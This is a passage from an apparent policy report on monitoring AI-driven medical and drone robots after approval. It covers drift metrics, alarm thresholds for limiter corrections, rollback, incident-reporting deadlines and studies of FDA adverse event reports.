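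Relying on monitoring alone is a poor choice in example A because it would detect a torn vessel only after the tear. It makes more sense where fixed limits already prevent the worst outcomes. Until someone shows that those limits work with a changing policy, a developer can get much of the benefit of continual learning by collecting data from every robot and releasing a new frozen version once or twice a year.

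### Monitoring after approval

Even a frozen policy needs monitoring, because its surroundings change. The robot should log the policy version, sensor readings, commands, limiter corrections, alerts and takeovers. Such logging is practical with current equipment. According to the FDA, the clearance that gave Maestro its change control plan also allowed it to send event logs and operating data to the cloud over 5G or Wi-Fi.

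Drift in the inputs is measurable before anyone is hurt. One common measure, the population stability index, compares how often each range of values occurred in training and in recent use:

Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the share of training cases in range *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share of recent cases. Suppose soft, medium and stiff tissue made up 50%, 40% and 10% of training but 35%, 45% and 20% of recent operations. The index is about 0.13. By a convention from credit scoring, values above 0.1 deserve attention and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift. The index takes no account of danger, however, and a doubling of stiff tissue matters more here than the total suggests, because force rises faster in stiff tissue while the arm is stopping.

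Counts of limiter corrections give earlier warning than counts of injuries. If the limiter has to correct a forbidden command in one operation per 1,000, the developer should expect two such operations in 2,000. With an alarm threshold of six, the developer would have a 1.7% chance of a false alarm and a 93% chance of detecting a rise to five per 1,000. One hundred hospitals each performing 300 operations a year would complete 2,000 operations in less than four weeks. Even if the injury rate also rose fivefold, from one to five per 10,000 operations, the developer would expect only one injury in that period.

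These triggers are illustrative:

| Signal | Example A | Example B | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections by the limiter or monitor | Operations with a forbidden command reach six in a block of 2,000 | Twice the usual number per 100 flight hours | Investigate, and restrict use if the cause is unclear |
| Takeovers for safety reasons | More than 5% of operations in a month | Two in a week | Review the logs with the people who took over |
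| Unfamiliar conditions | Drift index above 0.25 | A new type of pylon | Test the policy in those conditions before continuing |
| Possible harm | A vessel injury | Contact with the wires or another drone | Stop using that machine or team, and check whether the cause affects others |
| Failed safeguard | The limiter misses a dangerous command | The recovery autopilot fails | Withdraw that version everywhere |

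A single injury is a reason to investigate but not always to withdraw the product. At the target rate, 30,000 operations a year would produce about three injuries, so a rule requiring permanent withdrawal after the first injury would almost certainly remove a policy that meets its target.

The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to roll back an update. Restoring the previous version helps if the update caused the problem, but not if a new camera at the hospital caused it, because the old policy has not been tested with that camera either.

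American requirements for monitoring AI performance are still developing. The FDA asked in September 2025 for public comments on how to measure performance in real use, and Congress has ordered the agency to report on whether it needs new powers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### What incident reports reveal

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. In the United States they normally have 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm. Under the MDR the limit is 15 days for most serious incidents, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. An American drone operator under Part 107 has ten days to report a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property.

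Such reports can reveal mechanical faults. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 FDA reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Common problems included broken pieces falling into patients and electrical arcing. But the FDA's database does not record how many operations had no incident, so researchers can't calculate a failure rate from it. Companies also don't report every injury on time, or at all. In 2013 Michol Cooper and colleagues found late and missing reports of robotic surgery injuries by comparing the database with court records and news coverage.

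Faults in AI are harder to recognise. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 were potentially related to the AI, but 148 contained too little information to tell. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of the reports they could link to AI devices concerned fewer than five products. This may reflect who files reports more than which products are safe.

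A retraction policy could be especially hard to identify as the cause of an injury. If it pulls slightly too hard and a vessel bleeds, no part of the robot has broken, and the surgeon may record an ordinary complication. The hospital would have to compare the robot's log with the video to identify the cause, so the developer should make the log available for every unexpected bleed, even if no one suspects the robot.
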